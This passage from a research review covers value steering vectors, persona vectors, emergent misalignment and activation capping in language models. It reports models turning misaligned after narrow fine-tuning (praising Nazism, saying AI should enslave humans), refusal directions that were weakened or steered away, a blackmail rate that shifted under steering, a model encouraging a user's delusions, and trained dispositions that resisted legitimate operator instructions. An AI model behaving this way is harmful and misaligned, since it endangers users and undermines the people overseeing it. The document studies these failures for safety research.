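Larger models matched the theory better. With the difference method, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B model. It fell to 0.24 in the version of the 9B model further trained as an assistant, so the match is weakest in the kind of model people use.

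Several checks suggest that the match is not due to the choice of sample. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 new examples per value, and again after rewording every question and answer. The difference method still gave correlations of 0.44 to 0.53. The result was similar for a different theory, which sorts six moral foundations into two families. Vectors within a family were more alike than vectors from different families.

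The reported significance is harder to interpret because the tests treated the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors. Many arguments must also have served as examples of several values, since the main source contained 9,324 arguments but produced about 25,500 examples. If people who write about achievement also tend to write about power, their vectors will be similar partly because they come from the same texts. When the researchers favoured arguments with only one value label, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. Only about half of this sample had a single label, so some overlap probably remained.

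The modest match therefore shows that the models have learned something from human text about which values go together. As with the arrangement of emotion vectors, much of the match may come from vocabulary and topic, which rewording does not remove. The match also does not show that a model holds any of these values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between recognising a value in a text and endorsing or following it.

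The circle helped to predict the side effects of steering. Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards one value and counted how often it then picked answers that expressed each of the others. With vectors that matched the circle, neighbouring values tended to gain more than opposite ones. The trained vectors showed little of this pattern in Qwen and the reverse in Llama. Yet in Qwen the trained vector made the model choose the target value 9.6 percentage points more often, almost as much as the 11.7 points with the difference method. A vector can therefore steer a model towards a value without capturing how that value relates to others. In Llama, the trained vector was also much worse at steering towards the target value, with a gain of 6 points compared with 18 for the difference method.

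### A push only when the request needs one

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whether the question is about astronomy or about whether to care for an ageing parent. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) adjusted the steering according to the request and the model's current state.

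The researchers first had to make sure that each vector encoded the intended value. When they asked GPT-4o for texts for and against security, the texts in favour often mentioned "digital" or "financial" security, while the texts against rarely did. A vector made from these texts would have pointed partly towards computers and money. They instead asked for 100 texts that expressed the value, and then for a version of each with the same setting and sentence structure but the opposite attitude.

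From these pairs they trained a probe that estimates the probability that an activation a expresses the value:

P(a) = σ(w·a + b), with v = w/‖w‖.

Here σ is the logistic curve, w and b come from training, and v is the value vector. A separate classifier g reads the request x and estimates whether it concerns values. The method then looks for the smallest push ε that solves

minimise |ε|, subject to P(a + ε·v) ≥ P₀ whenever g(x) > g₀,

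where P₀ is the required probe reading and g₀ the threshold of the gate. If the gate is open and the reading is too low, the solution is

ε = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·a − b) / ‖w‖.

Otherwise ε is 0. Suppose P₀ is 90% and w has length 2. With the gate open, the pushes would be as follows.

| Reading before | Push ε | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.60 | 90% |
| 86% | 0.20 | 90% |
| 92% | 0 | 92% |

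Jin and colleagues applied this to every token in each layer where the probe was accurate, except the last five. They left those out because steering them made the text less fluent.

In Llama 2 7B, the method raised the success rate by an average of 29.6% in relative terms across the ten values, and at least 97% of answers remained fluent. Three human judges found that 79% to 87% of the method's answers favoured the intended value, compared with 47% to 52% for ordinary steering and 30% to 43% for a prompt. The method worked about equally well when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejected the value.

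The gate limited the damage that steering did to other abilities. Steering without it reduced the model's score on four subjects from a standard knowledge test from 0.476 to 0.272, while steering with it gave a score of 0.455. The damage may be specific to that model or setting. A later study that also omitted the gate found losses of less than two percentage points on the same test in three other models.

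This method is closer to context-dependent modulation than constant steering is. The gates that Masse and colleagues built needed a label for the current task, whereas this gate uses the request itself. The steering strength also varies with the activations. But part of what the method adds is still content, and the gate is a separate text classifier outside the model. The method also has an explicit objective, to keep the probe's reading at or above P₀. An inspector could easily read P₀, but it is a threshold for the probe's reading, not for what the model does.

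The vectors also did not fully match Schwartz's theory. Values in the same group tended to have similar vectors, but so did security and self-direction, which conflict in the theory. One reason may be that Jin and colleagues did not subtract the average of all the value vectors, so what the vectors shared made every pair look more alike.

### Pushing one value moves others

A person who becomes more ambitious may also become keener on status. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, measured a similar effect in language models, which they call value leakage. They steered Llama 3 8B towards one value i and checked how much another value j increased in its answers. They then divided this by the increase in j when they steered towards j directly:

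leakage ratio = max(increase in j when steering towards i, 0) / (increase in j when steering towards j).

If steering towards achievement raises power by 20 percentage points, and steering towards power itself raises it by 40, the ratio is 0.5. Without its gate, the method of Jin and colleagues had an average ratio of 0.673, meaning that an unintended value moved about two-thirds as far as it would have under deliberate steering. The gate might have reduced this movement if it had stayed closed for questions about other values.

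The proposed remedy is to scale individual neurons instead of adding a vector. Each unit in a feed-forward block, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Yang and colleagues selected the roughly 3% of units whose vectors pointed most strongly along or against the value direction, and changed each activation m to

m′ = m·(1 + sign(m)·sign(s)·β),

where s is positive for a unit that points along the value direction and negative for one that points against it. With β = 0.9, a supporting unit with an activation of 2 rises to 3.8, and an opposing unit with the same activation falls to 0.2. A unit at 0 stays at 0, because this is selective gain and not an added vector.

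Scaling the neurons worked well on the target values. Answers favoured achievement 6% of the time in the unsteered model, 28% with the vector method and 52% with scaled neurons. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The average leakage ratio fell to 0.402, and most of the remaining leakage stayed within the target value's group.

The ratio could be lower even if leakage did not fall, because scaling produced larger intended increases, which are the ratio's denominator. For example, if a value rises by 20 points as a side effect, the ratio is 0.67 when direct steering raises that value by 30 points and 0.40 when direct steering raises it by 50.

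It is also unclear how much leakage is a fault. Schwartz's theory predicts that achievement and power should rise together, and Abootorabi and colleagues count such effects in a vector's favour. Yang and colleagues accept that some leakage between related values is unavoidable. Leakage into unrelated or opposing values is more worrying, because someone strengthening benevolence could unknowingly strengthen power too.

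### Unprompted values and prompted values

A model can favour security because it was trained to, or because its instructions say "you value security". Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared these two causes by making a pair of vectors for each of the ten values. They gave models about 26,000 questions from real conversations, once without instructions and once with an instruction to hold the value. Each time, they compared the average activations for answers that expressed the value with those for answers that did not.

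The intrinsic vector (without the instruction) and the prompted vector (with it) partly overlapped. To see what each contributed alone, the researchers removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other. They then steered Qwen 2.5 7B and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages.

| Vector | Average increase on a 6-point scale |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 |
| Prompted | 2.21 |
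| Intrinsic, without the part shared with prompted | 0.47 |
| Prompted, without the part shared with intrinsic | 1.62 |

The shared part seems to encode most of a value's meaning. The directions common to each pair also formed clusters that roughly followed Schwartz's circle, while the directions that separated the members of a pair did not.

When steered towards achievement with the intrinsic vector, the model often wrote "work" and "project". With the prompted vector, it wrote "achievement" and "goals", and its answers were less varied. So the prompted vector made the model talk about the value more openly, which doesn't necessarily mean the model gave it more weight.

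The difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors was also similar for all ten values, as if the instruction added a general tendency to comply. Han and colleagues tested this by steering the model along the average difference under different instructions. Steering strengthened a value when the prompt told the model to hold it and weakened the value when the prompt told the model not to. Steering in the same direction also made the model obey prompts that encouraged it to answer harmful requests.

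This makes the distinction between an explicit objective and a disposition somewhat more concrete. A written instruction seems to work partly through the model's own representation of the value and partly through a tendency to follow instructions, which would work just as well for the opposite value.

### Choices, or only the language of a value?

Most of these experiments measured text. Jin et al. and Yang et al. asked models for advice on dilemmas, and another language model judged whether the answer favoured the target value. One dilemma was whether David should help a friend move house or go away for the weekend with his partner. After the vector method, the model said the decision was difficult and listed the advantages of helping. After neuron scaling, it replied "Of course!" and praised the selfless act. Under the judge's instructions, any answer that promised to weigh both sides failed,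 so a method could succeed by making the advice one-sided. The advice was also about what David should give up, rather than anything the model would have to give up itself.

The values that models express also change with the situation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave ten models a questionnaire and then 1,440 questions in which two opposing values conflicted. Tradition and benevolence had higher priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity and power had lower priority for nine. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the stated values of six models poorly predicted the actions they selected. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between stated values and the dialogue that models wrote, even when they reasoned about the values first.

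Economic games give a more direct measure, because the model has to name an amount. In the dictator game, one player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism from answers to moral dilemmas and used it to steer Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering toward altruism raised the average gift from 15 to 55 dollars. Steering away from it had weaker effects, and beyond a certain strength it made the model more generous again, so selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model.

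In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two versions of the dictator game that differed only in calling the player "generous" or "selfish", and made a vector from the features that separated them. They calculated the model's gift from next-token probabilities, so its explanations did not affect the result. In the trust game, where a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not just favour larger numbers.

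It is less certain that the vector encodes altruism. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Steering towards generosity made the model offer more, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A pure altruist would accept smaller offers, so the vector may encode a preference for equal shares more than concern for the other player's welfare.

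Sun and Zhang also steered the model towards forgiveness in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before. As they increased the steering strength, another language model rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money. A researcher who judged only the text would have thought that the vector worked. The model wrote about rebuilding trust carefully and proposed a small first payment of around 30 dollars.

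| Experiment | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Choice between two written answers |
| Jin and colleagues | Written advice, judged by a model and by people |
| Yang and colleagues | Written advice, judged by a model |
| Han and colleagues | Questionnaire ratings and judged answers to dilemmas |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | Questionnaire ratings and judged answers to conflicts, without steering |
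| Sun and Zhang | Amounts and moves in games, as well as judged text |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Amounts in games |

Even in the games, the model lost nothing by being generous, because the money was imaginary and giving it away interfered with no other goal. The experiment on o3 came closer to a real conflict, since keeping a promise meant leaving a task unfinished, but it changed the model's beliefs and did not use value vectors.

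## Are values carried by modulation more stable?

Steering can make a model more generous in a game, but the generosity might not last if developers train the model further, as they often do to teach it new facts or a new style.

### The argument from separate timescales

A modulating part is usually much smaller than the network it modulates, so developers could keep it fixed, or train it slowly, for example at one-hundredth of the ordinary learning rate, while the rest learns. The gated networks that kept old skills had fixed gates. Byrnes describes a similar arrangement in the brain, where largely innate circuits stay much the same while the cortex learns.

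A fixed gain doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. Suppose a robot's caution signal has a stored weight of 1 and a gain of 3, so its effective weight is 3, while its speed signal has an effective weight of 2. If later training rewards fast deliveries, it can lower caution's stored weight to 0.5. Caution's effective weight is then 1.5, so speed outweighs it even though the gain is still 3. A high gain makes this easier because it speeds up learning. Under plain gradient descent, the effective weight changes nine times as fast with a gain of 3 as with a gain of 1.

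Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran an experiment close to this example. They built a selective gain into the weights of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To shorten the models' answers, they found a direction d associated with brevity and changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + a·d·dᵀ·W,

where d has length 1. This multiplies whatever the matrix writes along d by 1 + a. With a = 0.5, a contribution of 2 along d becomes 3, while a contribution of 0 stays at 0. In other copies of the models, they weakened a direction associated with refusing harmful requests.

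They then trained all the weights further on ordinary data, either by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which another model scores its answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Measure | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |
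| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, but they were enough to restore most of the refusal behaviour. Further training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, so the models must have recovered the behaviour through other pathways, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Checking only that the edit was intact would not have revealed that its effect had mostly disappeared.

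The behaviour that came back was from the models' original training, and it may have returned easily because the circuits for it still existed. Brevity, which the new data hardly counteracted, lasted better on average. It disappeared completely in one model after supervised fine-tuning, but in two others the answers became even shorter. How long a built-in gain lasts therefore seems to depend on the model and on how strongly the new data counteract it.

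### The argument from shared control

A broad modulatory setting affects many kinds of conduct at once, so a small shift in it can change them all. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of misconduct in each of 20 situations, which corresponds to log-odds of about −3. If it faced each situation once, we would expect about one bad response. If each situation has its own setting and training raises the log-odds in one of them by 2, the expected number rises to about 1.2. If all 20 share a setting, the same increase applies to every situation. The chance of misconduct in each becomes 27%, and we would expect more than five bad responses.

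The same arithmetic makes the damage easier to repair. Lowering s by 2 restores good conduct in all 20 situations, including any that the developers never tested. So values held in a shared setting should be easy to damage and to restore, as long as training moves that setting.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, provides a way to measure such shifts. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information) in two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

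An automated pipeline carries out the usual method for computing steering vectors. A person supplies only the name and description of a trait, and the pipeline writes the contrasting prompts and computes the vector from the model's answers.

Steering with the vectors had the expected effects. The evil vector, for example, made the models talk about unethical acts. The vectors also worked as probes. When the researchers varied how strongly a system prompt encouraged a trait, activity along the trait's vector before the answer began predicted how much of the trait the answer would show.

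The researchers then fine-tuned the models on data that brought out bad traits. Some of these datasets looked harmless. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Across datasets, the shift along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the model showed the corresponding trait afterwards.

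They could also predict the change before training. For each prompt in a dataset, they compared the dataset's answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = mean[(a_data − a_own)·v],

where a_data and a_own are the activations for the two answers and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answers average 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 2, the difference is 3, and training should make the model more sycophantic.

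This also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Training on the conversations with the largest projection differences produced more of the trait than training on random ones. The pattern held after another language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining conversations were not obviously bad, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector.

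These results fit the argument from shared control, since training on particular answers changed a general trait. But a fixed vector may not represent the same trait as the weights change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which mapped many traits with persona vectors, leaves open whether such a map remains accurate after fine-tuning.

### Supplying the trait during training

Anthropic tried to stop a model from acquiring a bad trait by adding the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The researchers compare this method, called preventative steering, to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to change in order to produce it.

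For example, suppose training raises the log-odds of a flawed answer from 0 to 4. These log-odds are the sum of a setting t that affects only this task, a shared setting s, and a temporary push c from the vector. Both t and s start at 0 and change at the same rate. Without a push, each ends at 2, which gives the 27% chance of misconduct in the earlier example. With a push of c = 3, t and s need to add up to only 1, so each ends at 0.5. Once the push is removed, the chance of misconduct elsewhere is about 8%.

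The push also makes the model learn less about the task. This is good if the task is giving bad advice, but not if the data also contain something useful. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this by teaching Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its original training, each in 20 short conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. They wanted to keep the fine-tuning from also making it hallucinate more.

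Preventative steering gave 79% accuracy on the new facts, compared with 37% for subtracting the vector after training, when each was used at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtraction also reduced scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but preventative steering did not. When the training data were harmless, preventative steering still hardly changed MMLU scores, and it reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero.

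A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), found weaker protection and a side effect. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that made them show sycophancy or hallucination in 89% to 100% of answers. With the strongest preventative steering, the models still showed sycophancy in 28% to 76% of answers and hallucination in 70% to 95%. Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain much of the difference.

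Hallucination steering had a side effect on refusals. As its strength rose, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72% to 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and in Llama it raised the share from 8% to 12%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so a developer who checked only ability and the target trait would have missed the change in refusals. Each result comes from a single training run, but the size of the change suggests that the hallucination vector shares some of its effects with whatever controls refusal.

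### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazi ideology and say that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions chosen to bring out such answers, 20% of its responses were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models.

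Training on the same insecure code did not produce broad misalignment when Betley and colleagues added a harmless reason to the requests, such as a user wanting flawed code for teaching. They suggest that the intention implied by the assistant's answers matters more than the answers themselves. Training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, also caused misalignment, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

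Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen in the misaligned models and steered the original model with each. The ten features that stood out made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

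The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. Many of the ten stayed active through long stretches of text and did not obviously depend on particular words, so they were more like a broadcast than most features. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and becoming more like a malicious one was an easy way to make all 6,000 flawed answers more likely.

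Training on code alone changed what the model said about politics and health, which is evidence of fragility. But no single setting controlled all of the model's behavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. The models trained on insecure code also still usually refused openly harmful requests.

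Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later supported the main finding in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where they found similar features in four open models. Steering with individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also nearly restore a misaligned model's normal behavior. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

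*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving its questionnaire answers when it plays various characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, a shift in the assistant character alone would be enough to explain the misalignment.

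### Why repair can be cheap

Wang and colleagues also tried to realign a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code. They trained it for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct answers about health reduced them to 0.5%.

The shared setting explains why health advice could undo damage that came from code. In the earlier notation, good health advice lowers s but has little effect on t, the habit specific to programming. Consistent with this, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Neither repair was complete, and on a broader set of tests some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

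The original alignment training may also make repair easier. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rehearsal priming effect", in which earlier alignment leaves a trace in the model, so that it realigns faster when trained on alignment data again. This would make repair quick even without a shared setting. Repairing misaligned models that never had alignment training would help separate the two explanations.

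If narrow training can spread bad conduct, it may also spread good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model trained on the ordinary data. When the new conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

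Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on a 0-to-1 scale in a model without any of this reinforcement learning and in one trained on beneficial traits.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
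| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at health advice, but the damage spread less in the model trained on beneficial traits. So broad dispositions need not be fragile. The cause is uncertain because the comparison model had no such reinforcement learning, and a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection. The tests also measured only behavior, so they don't show whether the resistance came from a shared setting or from many separate habits.

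### Drift within a conversation

A model's character can also change during a conversation, while its weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to ones that resembled the ordinary assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations during its ordinary behaviour minus its average across the roles.

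Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual position on the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality. Position on the axis correlated moderately with harmful answers to a later request (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Distance from the assistant was not harmful in itself, since an angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far away but only the demon often gave harmful answers.

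The user's latest message predicted the model's next position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but poorly predicted how far the model moved from its previous position (R² of 0.10). The models seem to recompute their position at each turn rather than drift gradually, much as Claude seems to do with emotions. Post-training sets where a model usually starts, as it does for emotion vectors, but little keeps it there if the user's messages keep moving it in the same direction.

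Lu and colleagues therefore put a lower limit on the model's position, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they change the activation h to

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the limit. With τ = 5, an activation at 2 along the axis moves up to 5, while one at 7 stays where it is. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which was roughly the average for the ordinary assistant.

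Capping in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious role. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the layers and the limit partly by the results on these tests, so new tests might show some loss. When they applied capping and replayed the conversation about delusions, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the user.

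Holding a broad signal steady can therefore make behavior more stable when the conversation changes. But the right limit depends on the setting. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set in English did not carry over to other languages. Further training could cause a similar problem by changing what a position on the axis means. Rohde and Di Paolo's robot went wrong in this way when its movements changed but the signal guiding its learning did not.

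### The missing comparison

To test whether modulation makes values more stable, researchers would have to give copies of a model the same value by modulation, by ordinary fine-tuning and by written instruction, and then train all the copies further. No such test seems to have been published. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers have rarely compared steering with fine-tuning at all. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares how well prompting, steering and fine-tuning produce 50 behaviours, but not how well they preserve them. Glass and colleagues did train their models further, but did not compare them with models that had acquired the same behaviour through training alone.

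In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) come closest to the three-way comparison. They gave three small models 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious, by system prompt, by steering and by fine-tuning. They then told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, and used a classifier to identify the character from each answer. Characters set by a system prompt often vanished. Steered characters persisted much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and fine-tuned characters persisted best on average. Another language model rated the fine-tuned answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. But the test used an instruction to disrupt the characters, which may especially affect those that were themselves set by an instruction.

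Trained dispositions can also resist instructions that developers would want a model to follow. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some trained decisions persisted despite a legitimate operator's system-level instructions, and that fine-tuning sometimes made this worse.

A direct test could use the habit of admitting uncertainty. Researchers would adjust the three methods until each copy admitted uncertainty in, say, 90% of suitable cases and did equally well on other tasks. They would then train every copy on the same data, along with a control copy that never received the value. Suppose the control admits uncertainty 40% of the time before this training and 45% after it, while one of the other copies falls from 90% to 75%. The share of the value that remains is

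(75 − 45) / (90 − 40) = 0.6.

The further training should use several datasets, including an unrelated one, one with a small and gradually increasing share of overconfident answers, and a narrow bad one like the insecure code. One version of the training should include the written instruction and another should omit it, because a model trained on the instruction alongside overconfident answers may learn to ignore it.

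The modulated copy would also need two versions, one with the modulating part frozen and one where it can change. The argument from separate timescales would gain support if the frozen version kept more of the value. To test for shared control, the researchers could check whether honesty about mistakes and sources declined along with the habit of admitting uncertainty.

They should also subtract the value's vector from the fine-tuned copy and see how much of the habit remains. Research on persona features suggests that ordinary fine-tuning often works by shifting activations along a few shared directions, so the fine-tuned copy may also carry much of its value by modulation.

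## Are values carried by modulation harder to inspect?

If fine-tuning often works by shifting activations along a few shared directions, inspectors have fewer places to look for what a model has learned to favour. They still have to detect the modulating signal, interpret it, and predict how it will affect the network's behaviour. Detection can be easy while interpretation and prediction remain hard, because a signal's effect depends on all the parts of the network that receive it.

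Suppose two robots follow the receptor equation from earlier, g_i = 1 + r_i·m. Each has a speed signal of strength 2 and a caution signal of strength 1, and an inspector measures a modulator level of m = 1 in both. In the first robot, only the caution units are sensitive, with r = 2, so caution rises to 3 and outweighs speed. In the second, only the speed units are sensitive, also with r = 2, so speed rises to 6. Even a correct measurement of the modulator therefore doesn't tell the inspector which robot will slow down for a child.

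In the work on emotions in Claude, a probe might detect desperation that never showed in the text, but a probe that seemed to detect a lasting emotional state accurately had probably learned something else.

### One direction with four effects

Inspectors who interpret a direction usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. In 2024 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described two claims within this hypothesis. "Composition as addition" means that a network represents two concepts together by adding their vectors, so the vector for informal feedback is the sum of the vectors for "feedback" and "informal style". "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the same concept, or more confidence that the concept is present. If both claims hold,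 a direction has the same meaning at any strength and in combination with any other directions.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each claim. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction together with four strengths. At each strength, adding the vector steered a language model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

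A few ordinary units could produce such effects. Many units output nothing until their input passes a threshold, and then output the excess. Suppose three units with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 all receive a push of strength α, and a later unit adds their outputs with weights of 1, −2 and 1.

| Strength α | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
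| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The combined signal peaks at strength 2 and disappears by strength 3. Units with other thresholds could activate other tasks at different strengths along the same direction. Adding two vectors can work in a similar way. If each contributes 1 to a unit whose threshold is 1.5, the unit responds only when both are present.

This makes it harder to read a value from a direction alone. If an inspector adds a direction at strength 1 and sees the model become more honest, they might label the direction "honesty", but a signal along that direction at strength 3 might do something very different. Two signals that each passed inspection might also have an effect together that neither has separately. With 20 modulating signals, there are 190 pairs to check. If each signal can be on or off, there are more than a million combinations,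 even at fixed strengths.

An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which can search thousands of dimensions for any direction that produces the desired effect, and the model may never produce such a vector in ordinary use. Hewitt expected this objection and sees no reason to regard averaged activations or sparse autoencoder features as more natural. An average of many activations is also strange in a space of that size, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

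The reply is stronger for steering than for monitoring. How well a vector steers a model does not show whether the model itself uses that direction to represent something, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The experiments show that the two claims can fail in ordinary language models, but not how often they fail for directions that a model produces unprompted. But averaged vectors have already shown milder versions of the problem. For example, adding more of the "angry" vector first raised and then lowered Claude's rate of blackmail.

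Other evidence suggests that a vector can change behaviour without matching the model's own representation of the concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should decompose it into features for that concept. Shukla tested this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The right features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder may partly explain this result, since its features don't necessarily correspond to the concepts the researchers labelled.

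### A map of 53 traits

Persona vectors have been more useful for mapping a model's character as a whole. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* computes vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, covering therapy, primary teaching, work as an AI agent and general character. Another language model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each trait appeared in the answers, first without steering and then at increasing steering strengths. The table gives the rules for sorting the traits and the number in each group.

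| Group | Score without steering | Rise at full strength | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Suppressed | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Resisted | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable examples | 1 | 6 |

Both models expressed all nine traits for agents, including resourcefulness and ethical conduct. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 therapy traits were desirable. For 16 of them, the judgement matched whether the models expressed the trait. The exception was an exploratory style, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

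For traits that a model already expresses, the vectors seem to add little. The researchers also correctly predicted each trait's group from unsteered answers alone for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the prediction and the final sorting both use the score of 70. Still, it makes sense to watch what a model does before using around ten hours of computing per trait to look inside the model.

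An inspector can learn more from the vectors about traits that a model doesn't show. When the researchers asked gpt-oss to write evil answers, it refused, so they had no examples from which to compute a vector. They took one from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a version fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to about 62, although scores varied greatly between answers. When the model still refused, it did so in its written reasoning, after identifying where the reasoning was heading.

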